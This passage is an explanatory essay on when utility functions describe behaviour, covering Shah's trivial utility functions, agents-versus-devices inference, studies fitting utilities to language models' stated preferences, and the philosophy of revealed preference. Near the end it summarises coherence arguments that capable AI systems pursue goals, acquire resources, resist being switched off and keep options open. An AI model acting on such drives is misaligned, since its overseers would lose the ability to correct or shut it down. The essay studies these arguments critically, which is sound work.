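Many utility functions fit the same behaviour, but some are more informative than others. Assigning 3, 2 and 1 to tea, coffee and water summarises a café customer's choices and predicts what she will take from new menus. Shah's function, which gives 1 to whatever an agent does, only repeats the behaviour. We can tell such functions apart by checking whether they are shorter than a list of the behaviour and whether they predict choices that the observer didn't use to construct them.

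### Counting the entries

In a comment on his own post, Shah presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a result about describing choices compactly. With *N* possible outcomes, a list of what an agent chooses from every pair has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking with *N* entries contains the same information. For 500 outcomes, the ranking has 500 entries instead of 124,750.

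The saving is much larger for lotteries. There are infinitely many of them, so no list could record a choice from every pair. But if the agent's preferences meet the axioms, *N* utilities are enough to work out all of them. (Shah sets aside the technicality that an exact utility may have infinitely many digits.)

A ranking is shorter than a list of choices because it rules out most patterns of choice. Ten options form 45 pairs, so listing the choice from each pair takes 45 yes-or-no answers, or 45 bits, but 22 bits are enough to specify a ranking of the ten. Functions that can fit every pattern can't describe all of them more briefly than a list does. The menu-dependent function, for example, needs 90 numbers for these 45 pairs, two for each pair.

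Shah's utility function over histories isn't shorter than a description of the behaviour either. Suppose a robot observes before each action whether a light is on. By step 20 there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of observations. The function needs an entry for each of them, and so does a list of what the robot would do. If the robot always twitches, one line describes its policy, and the utility function repeats that line and assigns a 1 to histories that match it.

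A list that doubles in length at every step soon becomes too long for any machine to store. Any real machine's policy must therefore have a shorter description, which might be a goal or a few simple reflexes.

### Goals against reflexes

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares these two kinds of description. A system is called a *device* when it is described as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when it is described by the goal it pursues. The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

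To turn such judgements into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues give each possible device a prior probability and work out how likely it would be to produce the observed actions. *M*_d is the average of these likelihoods, weighted by the priors. *M*_g is the corresponding average over possible goals, for agents that may sometimes fail to take the best action. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

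P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

We can favour brevity by giving shorter descriptions higher priors. In one version, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices that never err. An agent's only possible goals are the four balloons. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the average probability of its path is about 1 in 77 million across the devices and about 1 in 82,000 across the agents. The path is therefore about 940 times as likely if the triangle is an agent, and the probability that it is one is 99.9%.

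The test classifies a triangle that runs in circles for 25 steps as a device. It classifies one that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, as an agent, because simple reflexes would be even less likely to produce its path. After 100 random moves the result is 92% in favour of a device, but neither description predicts the moves well.

In another case, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, a device fits the path better. If they may change goals, an agent fits much better. An observer can say that an agent changed its mind, but each change counts against that description because the calculation gives it a low probability. An observer who needs a new goal at every step gains nothing by describing the triangle as an agent.

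### How the language of description affects the verdict

How the triangle is classified depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall is classified as a device. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, which someone might say the triangle wants to do.

An observer could avoid choosing a list by considering every description that a computer program can express, and giving shorter programs more weight. But some device programs would contain a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best actions. If the planner is *c* bits long, any agent can also be described as a device, in a program *c* bits longer. However long we watch, the evidence can never favour the agent description over the device description by more than 2^*c* to 1. This limit is about a million to 1 if *c* is 20, and 2 to 1 in a programming language with a one-bit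 command for planning.

Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by also penalising devices for the time they take to compute their actions. Their framework doesn't penalise agents for planning time, however, so everything might then look like an agent, since constructions like Shah's can rewrite a device as one. To offset this, they propose penalising agents too, for example by counting the length of the utility function twice. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's knowledge and biases.

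### Forecasting unseen choices

We can test predictions without settling on a programming language by fitting a utility function to part of a record of choices and counting how many of the rest it predicts correctly. If a customer takes tea over coffee and coffee over water, any ordinary utility function that fits without ties predicts that she will take tea over water. A menu-dependent function predicts nothing about a new menu, because the observer has to see the choice from that menu before assigning utilities to its options.

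Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this test to 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on outcomes that earlier answers had placed close together and that they had not yet compared often.

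A model's answers to the same question can vary, so no fixed utilities would fit them all. Mazeika and colleagues instead used a *Thurstonian model*, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

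The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. But 500 outcomes contain more than 20 million such sets, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 circles. Utility functions therefore fit these preferences closely but not exactly.

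Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities of outcomes predict preferences about lotteries, as we would expect from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. In more capable models, the utility they fitted to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This was true even when the prompt stated no probabilities. For example, one such lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, and its outcomes were wins by particular candidates.

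### How easy the comparisons are

Later models give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to compare every pair of 144 teaching scenarios. The fitted utilities matched 92.8% of its preferences, but this figure measures fit rather than prediction because he estimated the utilities from the same comparisons. Of the sets of three scenarios he sampled, 99.8% contained no circle.

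These percentages also depend on how hard the comparisons are. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles, one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. Suppose a model always chooses a scenario that follows a principle over a neutral one, and either of these over one that contradicts a principle, but chooses at random between scenarios of the same kind. Two thirds of the pairs contain scenarios of different kinds, so a utility function with only three values would predict all of those. It would also get about half of the remaining pairs right by chance, which makes about 84% overall. More than 97% of the sets of three scenarios would contain no circle, because a circle could arise only among three scenarios of the same kind.

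GPT-5.1 did better than this imaginary model, but 84% and 97% are fairer baselines than the 50% and 75% expected from coin tosses. The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, which range from a gift of $500,000 to a devastating asteroid impact, so a function that only separates good news from disasters will predict many of the choices between them.

### Order, wording and forced choice

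Even advanced models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. They therefore average the answers over both orders of the options, which turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 preference. Averaging made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting held-out choices, which they take as strong evidence for their interpretation. But averaging would probably also improve prediction if the models had a bias towards "A" unrelated to indifference, because it would cancel much of that bias. And if the bias were strong enough to hide a weak preference, the average would wrongly show a tie.

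Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count such behaviour as inconsistent. Across 20 models, they also found fewer circles in more capable ones. For choices between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the rate of circles was −0.67. When they left out models with a strong bias towards one position, this weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For choices between work tasks, the correlation among the remaining models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because they regard circles as incoherent whether or not position bias causes them.

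The disagreement is partly about ties. Suppose a café customer likes all drinks equally and always takes the first one listed. If the menus read "tea, coffee", "coffee, water" and "water, tea", her choices form a cycle, but a utility function that gives every drink the same value fits them. An observer who records only what she takes will call her inconsistent, but will call her indifferent after trying each menu in both orders.

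Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether wording matters. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the labels "A" and "B", and placed the questions after long passages of software code. For the two models they report, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities were highly correlated. GPT-3.5 was less stable in the budget experiments, although rewording the prices also changed the arithmetic. The correlation across hundreds of outcomes can be high even if some close choices change.

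All of these checks still require the model to choose. A model that can't compare a new carbon tax with a pet parrot must answer "A" or "B" anyway, so the format nearly guarantees completeness. Mazeika and colleagues instead measure how decisive the answers are, and find that more capable models favour one outcome more consistently.

### From stated preferences to actions

A model's answers to questions about the state of the world have no consequences for it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) classes Mazeika and colleagues' data as stated preferences, and notes that these often differ from actual behaviour in both people and language models. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but this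 still compares one kind of answer with another.

Wang and colleagues required each model to start the task it chose. They first let the models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to devise 20 questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred answering these to answering any of nine types of real question from Quora, so the models' free writing predicted their later choices. The wording could explain part of the effect, since the models also preferred well-written questions and only the 20 new ones came from a language model.

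Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities predict how well a model performs. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if it won. The outcome was among the model's most preferred in one prompt and among its least preferred in the other. Three language models then judged the two pieces of writing without seeing the promises. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

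| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons the first won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is consistent with chance. The effect was no larger when the differences in utility were larger or when the models could reason before writing the essays. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse essays and that the judges could tell the difference.

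One could object that a utility maximiser would try harder only if it believed the promise, and a language model has little reason to think that an essay will save lives. Quality did fall when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so the models didn't entirely ignore the promises. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training could explain the drop. They also didn't test the most advanced models of the time.

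Other behaviour may be easier to predict. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A fitted utility function can therefore predict one kind of behaviour well and another poorly or not at all, so anyone who claims that it is accurate has to specify which choices it predicts.

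### Accurate forecasts without calculated utilities

A utility function can pass both tests even if nothing in the system corresponds to it. Orseau and colleagues give an example from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its neural networks chooses a move directly from the position, and it plays well even without searching through possible continuations. A full description of how this network works would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

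We have to look inside a system to find out whether it calculates utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that this is easier with a language model than with a person, because researchers can observe the computation that leads from a menu to a choice. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple *probes* to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as the model reads a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the answers. The activity therefore contains information about the model's preferences, but a probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use when it chooses. A stronger test would be to alter the activity and see whether the choices change as the utilities predict.

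## Whether a representation explains the behaviour

Even if a utility function correctly forecasts everything a café customer orders, saying that she prefers tea may not explain why she ordered it this morning. *Behaviourists* about preference hold that preferences are only patterns in what people choose, while *mentalists* hold that they are states of mind that help cause those choices. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) says that economists typically treat utilities as mere representations, while philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real.

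### The charge of circularity

In Molière's last play, a student doctor says that opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Critics accuse behaviourists of explaining choices in the same way:

1. "She prefers tea to coffee" means only that she chooses tea over coffee.
2. Nothing explains itself.
3. Therefore her preference for tea cannot explain why she chose it.

The argument works if the first premise is about a single choice, such as the one she made this morning. But behaviourists usually mean something broader. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) say that a person prefers one option to another if and only if they would choose it given the opportunity. A preference in this sense covers future mornings too, so it is a different fact from what she chose today, and the second premise doesn't apply.

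Even the student doctor's answer is somewhat informative, because it implies that the next dose will also work and that the patient didn't fall asleep just because it was late. Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that the philosopher Francesco Guala makes a similar point about preferences, which he regards as dispositions to choose. Guala thinks it is informative to know which circumstances trigger a choice, even if we don't know the mechanism.

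A critic can still object that the explanation is circular, because a pattern doesn't explain its own instances, or that it fails to give a cause, as a scientific explanation should. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2019) treats these as separate objections, and a reply to one may not answer the other.

Some explanations also tell us less than others. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, consider a man who buys insurance. We could say that he just likes buying insurance policies, or that he dislikes risk and insurance reduces it. Only the second explanation leads us to expect anything about how he will invest his savings.

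### An economics without minds

Gul and Pesendorfer were responding to economists who wanted to bring psychology and brain research into models of choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, divide their case into three claims:

- Only evidence about choices should be used to test economic theories.
- Two economic theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
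- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

The first claim is about evidence and the second is about what a theory of preferences means. Neither settles what counts as an explanation.

Behaviourists of this kind can accept that people have minds. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that an economist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine, meaning that she values it more than white, and still use "preference" as a technical term at work. On a view of this kind, which Beck attributes to the philosopher Christopher Clarke, to say that someone prefers one option to another is just to say that she would choose it in certain circumstances when both are available.

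The position has practical advantages. Economists mostly have data about choices, so if preferences are something other than choices, economists need an extra step to infer them from the data. Thoma adds that treating the process of choice as a black box keeps a clear boundary between economics and psychology, avoids commitments about mental processes that nobody understands well, and lets economic theories apply however people make their decisions.

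Beck replies that mentalists can have the same three benefits if they are *functionalists*, who think that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. A functionalist can say that whatever plays the role of a preference is one, and leave the details to psychologists. But she may then have to attribute mental states to anything that plays that role, perhaps including a committee. Guala avoids this by treating preferences as psychological only when the chooser is a human individual.

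Another defence, by the philosopher Don Ross, is that economics is about markets, so individual peculiarities don't matter. The crowd of random shoppers whose average purchases satisfied GARP shows how this could be true. Moscati answers that many economists study individual decisions, and that Ross's view doesn't help us understand their models.

Some of those models also rely on more than people's choices. Moscati reports an objection by Ran Spiegler, Andrew Caplin and others that Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation includes preferences between situations the person could never choose between. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal, and therefore already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

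### Choices based on a mistake

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that we can't identify preferences with choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. Beck illustrates the argument with an example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she does next time. If Sam had known what was on the spoon, she would have chosen differently even with the same preferences.

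This problem doesn't arise in standard models of shopping because they assume that shoppers know what they are buying. In models of choice under uncertainty, beliefs and utilities are separate, and choices depend on both.

A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances. To say that Sam prefers avocado cream is to say that she would choose it if she knew which bowl was which. Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to remove. Thoma accepts that some of them have to come back, but only in describing the options. As Beck sets out her proposal, it has two conditions:

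1. The description of the options must fit what the agent believes about them, provided that her relevant beliefs are consistent.
2. The description must include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice in some situation.

We can describe Sam's choice as "avocado cream" and leave out the colour of the bowl if it would never affect what she chooses. Her preferences are still just patterns in her choices when we describe the options this way, and we don't have to say what motivated those choices.

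Beck thinks the second condition relies on the information it was supposed to avoid. Some perceived features affect Sam's choices, and the natural explanation is that she cares about them. Dreier and others had already proposed describing options by the features that matter to the agent. If Thoma's rule selects the same features, Beck says, the two approaches differ only in wording.

This is a good objection to the claim that Thoma's rule avoids facts about motivation. But if the difference is only verbal, it doesn't show that mentalists are right either. We could find out which features affect Sam's choices by changing what she believes and watching what she does. A mentalist still has to show that we gain something by adding that she cares about those features.

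### Whether preferences are like electrons

Dietrich and List think we should accept preferences for the same reason that we accept electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but charged particles leave visible trails in a cloud chamber, and our best physical theories need electrons to explain what we see. Similarly, archaeologists find pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In both cases the theory is about more than the evidence for it. Dietrich and List argue as follows:

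1. Our best economic theories of decision-making contain things that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories are committed to, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. Therefore we should provisionally accept that these preferences and beliefs are real.

They add that playing such a role is a sign of a mental state, even if there is more to mental states than their roles.

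Moscati objects that this argument makes preferences real by fiat, and that economists don't agree on a single best theory. Researchers who follow Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer explain choices by simple rules of thumb, without using preferences. By the same argument, their theories would commit us to the rules of thumb instead. Dietrich and List consider this research a legitimate rival, but they think it is still unclear whether it gives the best explanations.

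Utility functions are also easier to find than electrons. Any consistent choices among finitely many options can be represented by one, whatever produced the choices, so finding one is weaker evidence for a state of mind than a particle's trail is for the particle. The comparison is more convincing if the same utilities also account for something we didn't use to construct them, such as what the person says or how she behaves in a new situation.

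Dietrich and List accept that the dispute sometimes makes no practical difference. If an agent's choices among certain outcomes fit exactly one ranking, the ranking and the choices contain the same information, so one might regard what else the preferences are as a mainly metaphysical question. The dispute has practical consequences when several explanations fit the choices, as with Sen's polite dinner guest. A guest who wants to be polite and a guest who wants to be admired may take the same apple, but would give different reasons and might behave differently elsewhere.

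Dietrich and List would therefore also use people's reports about themselves and, where it helps, physiological evidence. An economist could still insist on using only choices, for instance to keep economics separate from psychology. They find this restriction somewhat arbitrary but not incoherent. It wouldn't make her a behaviourist, because she could treat choices as evidence of something in the mind, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

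Another of Guala's examples, which Beck discusses, shows how other evidence could help. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. Their behaviour is the same, but Tony's regret suggests that he would contribute if he expected his neighbours to.

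A behaviourist can describe this difference as a difference in what the two would do. Beck objects that the behaviourist has no straightforward explanation of why regret should be a clue to it. She might answer that people who express regret have usually behaved this way in the past. That would let her predict behaviour from regret, but it wouldn't explain why they go together. A mentalist can explain both by what Tony wants.

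### Unifying choices or finding their cause

Vredenburgh defends behaviourists by rejecting the view of explanation that both objections rely on. She proposes that they adopt a *unificationist* account, on which we explain facts by showing that many of them follow from a few patterns. For example, falling apples, the tides and the orbits of planets all follow from Newton's laws.

A ranking of ten drinks similarly covers the choices from all 45 pairs. On the unificationist account, we can explain a customer's choice of tea over coffee by fitting it into a pattern with the other 44 choices. The explanation doesn't have to mention a cause, and it isn't circular because the pattern includes much more than this choice. The account also gives us a reason to reject Shah's function for the twitching robot, because the function only restates the behaviour and so doesn't unify anything.

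A well-known problem for unificationists is that inferences often work in both directions. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. We can likewise derive the customer's choices from the ranking or the ranking from her choices. Unificationists have tried to say which derivations count as explanations. Mentalists have a simpler answer, because they think the customer's preferences cause her choices and not the other way round.

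Some philosophers have argued that behaviourists can give causal explanations too. On the *interventionist* account of causation, one thing causes another if intervening to change only the first would change the second as a result. Suppose a customer chooses coffee over tea, and later chooses a ticket for a chance of coffee over a ticket for the same chance of tea, as the independence axiom requires. If preferences are choices, her first preference causes her second only if intervening on the first choice alone would change the second.

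Beck thinks it wouldn't. If something pushed her hand towards the tea without changing whatever made her reach for the coffee, we would still expect her to choose the coffee ticket later. Her two choices agree because they have a common cause, and an intervention that changed both would have to change that cause. Behaviourists can instead treat her circumstances as the cause. Beck accepts that circumstances affect choices, but in cases like Tony's those circumstances have to include what people expect of others, which is again a fact about minds.

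### Coffee before a meeting

Beck also responds to one of Thoma's arguments against mentalism. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before important meetings to stay calm. To represent her choices, a utility function has to treat coffee on a quiet day and coffee before a meeting as different options. Thoma doubts that people form such detailed attitudes. On a quiet day, the woman may just think that coffee tastes nice, without considering meetings. We could call the whole process that leads to her choices a preference, but Thoma thinks this would explain no more than the behavioural interpretation does.

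Beck argues that a utility function that covers many choices would explain more, because it limits what the process behind them could be like. Suppose we observe the woman only on quiet days and give coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. This fits the record, but it is false as a claim about the process behind her choices, because it rules out a process that responds to meetings. Beck draws on Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a *program explanation*, which tells us about an event's causes by narrowing down the possibilities, without specifying which one occurred.

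The example works against a behaviourist who identifies preferences with recorded choices, but not against Clarke or Gul and Pesendorfer, who define preferences by what someone would choose. They too can say the function is wrong, because the woman would choose tea before a meeting. The remaining disagreement is whether "she prefers coffee on quiet days" also means that something in her is responsible for the pattern.

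Mentalists can also be accused of circularity. Hausman defines preferences as *total comparative evaluations*, which take account of everything the person considers relevant. Someone with true beliefs then chooses what she prefers almost by definition, so her preference is only a shallow explanation of a single choice. Moscati agrees with Erik Angner that economists rarely use such a demanding definition of preferences. Beck concludes that psychology will always explain single choices better than economics, which is better suited to patterns in large sets of choices.

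### Why the story behind a model matters

Dekel and Lipman are more interested in what makes a model useful than in what preferences are. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that an implausible story about how people decide doesn't refute a model of their choices, but they think a plausible story can give us more confidence in the model's predictions about new situations. If two models fit the data equally well and are equally easy to use, they would prefer the one that agrees with psychology.

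They imagine a black box that perfectly predicts someone's choice from any menu. The box would be hard to use. To design the best auction for that person, someone would have to test every possible set of rules, because the box wouldn't show which ones were worth trying. A less accurate theory with a few understandable principles might be more helpful.

In one example, Dekel and Lipman compare Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation with their own. A dieter can commit himself to a healthy dish, commit himself to a fattening one, or leave the choice open. He likes the first plan most and the second least. Suppose the utilities of the three plans are 10, 0 and 6. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, he knows that he will order the healthy dish if he leaves the choice open, but resisting temptation will reduce his utility by 4. In Dekel and Lipman's model, he might think he has a 60% chance of ordering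 the healthy dish and a 40% chance of giving in, so the expected utility of leaving the choice open is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Both models fit his ranking of the three plans, but the first predicts that he will always order the healthy dish at the restaurant, and the second that he will sometimes give in. The first also leads us to ask about the cost of self-control, and the second about how uncertain he is. We miss these differences if we look only at what the models imply about choosing between plans.

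Dekel and Lipman aren't committed mentalists, however. Suppose a psychologist measured someone's real utilities and found that they differed from an economist's more convenient ones. If both sets implied the same choices, Dekel and Lipman would keep the convenient set. They value psychology when it leads to better predictions. For instance, psychologists found that things people see around them can trigger cravings, and David Laibson used this finding to build a model in which such cues affect what people buy.

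Moscati thinks the debate is ultimately about the advantages and disadvantages of studying the mental processes behind people's choices. Even Thoma allows that this may be worthwhile when people systematically violate the theory. But a model that has fitted the old data perfectly can also fail in a new situation.

### Two shoppers with the same receipts

Carla and Dina each spend 12 a week on tea and coffee, always 6 on each, even when prices change. Carla compares the combinations she can afford, and the utility function *a* × *b* describes her tastes, where *a* is the amount of tea and *b* the amount of coffee. Dina divides her money in half because her mother did, and has never thought about it. Their receipts are identical, so *a* × *b* fits both women's purchases perfectly.

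One week, when tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, the shop introduces a pack of one tea and one coffee for 2. Carla now does best by spending all her money on packs.

| Shopper | Purchases without the pack | Purchases with the pack | Value of *a* × *b* with the pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 3 teas, 6 coffees | 6 packs (6 teas, 6 coffees) | 36 |
| Dina, if she keeps her habit | 3 teas, 6 coffees | 3 teas, 6 coffees | 18 |

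An economist who follows Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence has to make the same forecast for both women, because she has the same information about each. If she uses *a* × *b*, she will be right about Carla and wrong about Dina. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of preference doesn't cause the mistake, because if Dina would have ignored the pack, that definition implies that her preferences always differed from Carla's. The economist couldn't have learned this from the old receipts, but she might have learned it by asking the women how they shop or by watching whether they compare prices.

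On Vredenburgh's account, *a* × *b* seems to explain both sets of receipts equally well because it unifies them equally well. But the rule "spend half on each" is just as short and unifies them just as well, so unification alone doesn't tell us which of the two to extend to the pack. A mentalist would say that the function explains Carla's purchases but only describes Dina's. Hausman would probably deny that Dina has preferences between the combinations, since she has never compared them. For a functionalist, the answer depends on whether Dina's habit does what a preference does, and her habit doesn't respond when the same drinks become cheaper in another form.

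Evidence about minds doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either. Dina might notice the pack and start thinking about what she buys, or describe her habit as a careful decision if asked. But the difference between the women can affect a whole market. If a shop has 1,000 customers with these receipts, it will sell 6,000 packs if they are all like Carla and none if they are all like Dina. The shop can ignore how individuals decide only if it can estimate the number of each type some other way.

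We could forecast Carla's behaviour because the pack contained only tea and coffee. If the shop had introduced cocoa instead, we could not have used *a* × *b* to predict whether she would buy it. For that, we would need to know something about why she likes tea and coffee.

We would also need to know this if her information changed. Suppose the shop announces that its coffee has always been decaffeinated. Dina keeps buying it. Carla does too if she drinks coffee for the taste, but she stops if she drinks it to wake up. The function *a* × *b* fits Carla's old purchases in either case, but it doesn't separate her beliefs about coffee from what she wants out of it, and Hausman's argument requires that separation.

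Thoma's rule can represent both possibilities. If Carla's belief about caffeine affects her choice, "coffee with caffeine" and "coffee without caffeine" are different options. But to apply the rule before the announcement, an economist would already have to know whether caffeine matters to Carla. The economist could learn this from choice data alone, by telling some similar customers about the caffeine and seeing what they buy, but it would probably be easier to ask Carla why she drinks coffee.

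## Whether avoiding dominated choices makes an advanced AI a utility maximiser

Some AI researchers have used expected utility theory to predict how future machines will behave. They argue that a capable machine won't needlessly give up things it values, that only an expected utility maximiser is certain to avoid doing so, and that expected utility maximisers pursue goals. Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it in talks and essays.

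Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent each time to get the fruit it prefers. If the agent has an apple, a trader can swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple. The agent then has the same apple and three cents less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. One strategy *dominates* another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none, so keeping the apple dominates making the three trades.

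The whole argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If no expected utility function represents an agent, a series of choices can lead it into a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently capable agent avoids dominated strategies.
3. Therefore some expected utility function represents every sufficiently capable agent.
4. An agent that an expected utility function represents pursues goals.
5. Therefore every sufficiently capable agent pursues goals.

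People who worry about AI usually add that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.

Yudkowsky states the second premise cautiously, in a passage Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He says that if people can easily work out that some behaviour is dominated, strong enough optimisation should remove it. A very capable agent may still make such mistakes, he says, but we shouldn't expect to predict them. Most critics accept this and dispute either the step from a utility function to a goal or the claim about what happens to agents without a utility function.

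### From a utility function to a goal

In his 2018 post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that an agent can maximise a utility function without having a goal. A function that gives 1 to whatever a policy does and 0 to anything else represents every policy, including those of things that don't seem to have goals. His examples include the twitching robot, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a list assigning a randomly generated action to every possible history. Nobody can run a money pump on these agents in any meaningful sense, because they don't seem to value anything they could lose.

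One could object that such agents aren't intelligent. Shah replies that an agent could predict the future accurately and know how to change it without its predictions ever affecting what it did. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that conclusion relies on assumptions about what people would build, which aren't part of the theorems. He also expects that an agent that stored a utility function and calculated with it would usually pursue goals, because a function it could store would have to be fairly simple.

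In a later comment, Shah imagines a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitivity there, and Shah finds it implausible that transitivity alone could imply that an AI system will take over the world.

He makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, we could make it slightly wrong by giving 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The fear makes sense only for functions that describe broad goals and get something important about them wrong.

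A critical reviewer of Shah's post agrees that the theorems don't show that an agent has goals, but denies that Yudkowsky claimed they do. The reviewer reads him as claiming that *if* an agent has goals, it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right model for such agents. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* fits this reading, because it defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. Shah also thinks the theorems describe how an agent with goals should choose. He wrote the post because readers of Yudkowsky's essays came away thinking the theorems show that an agent has goals.

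On the weaker reading, we need some other reason to expect an advanced AI to have goals. The reviewer suggests that people will want machines that can make long-term plans, perhaps to defend against other machines, and that a system may develop goals even if nobody designed it to have any. Shah wrote in a reply that powerful AI systems had come to seem more likely to be goal-directed since he published the post, because ordinary deep reinforcement learning looked more likely to produce such systems.

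Another approach is to ask what most utility functions would lead an agent to do. Alex Turner described results of this kind in the comments on Shah's post. Suppose a robot comes to a fork, with one room to the left and three to the right, and cares only about which room it ends up in. If we assign values to the four rooms at random, the best room is on the right three times out of four. So under most such functions the robot does best by turning right, which keeps more options open, and functions that reward twitching on the spot are unusual.

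The result depends on what we assign the values to. If we assign them at random to whole histories, which include the robot's actions, and the robot can act in equally many ways after either turn, the best history starts with a left turn half the time. The robot then no longer tends to keep its options open.

### World-states and world-trajectories

Ngo asks what it would mean for an agent to behave coherently over time. He considers an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It could have stayed in any of the three cities. Yudkowsky uses a similar trip as an example of incoherence.

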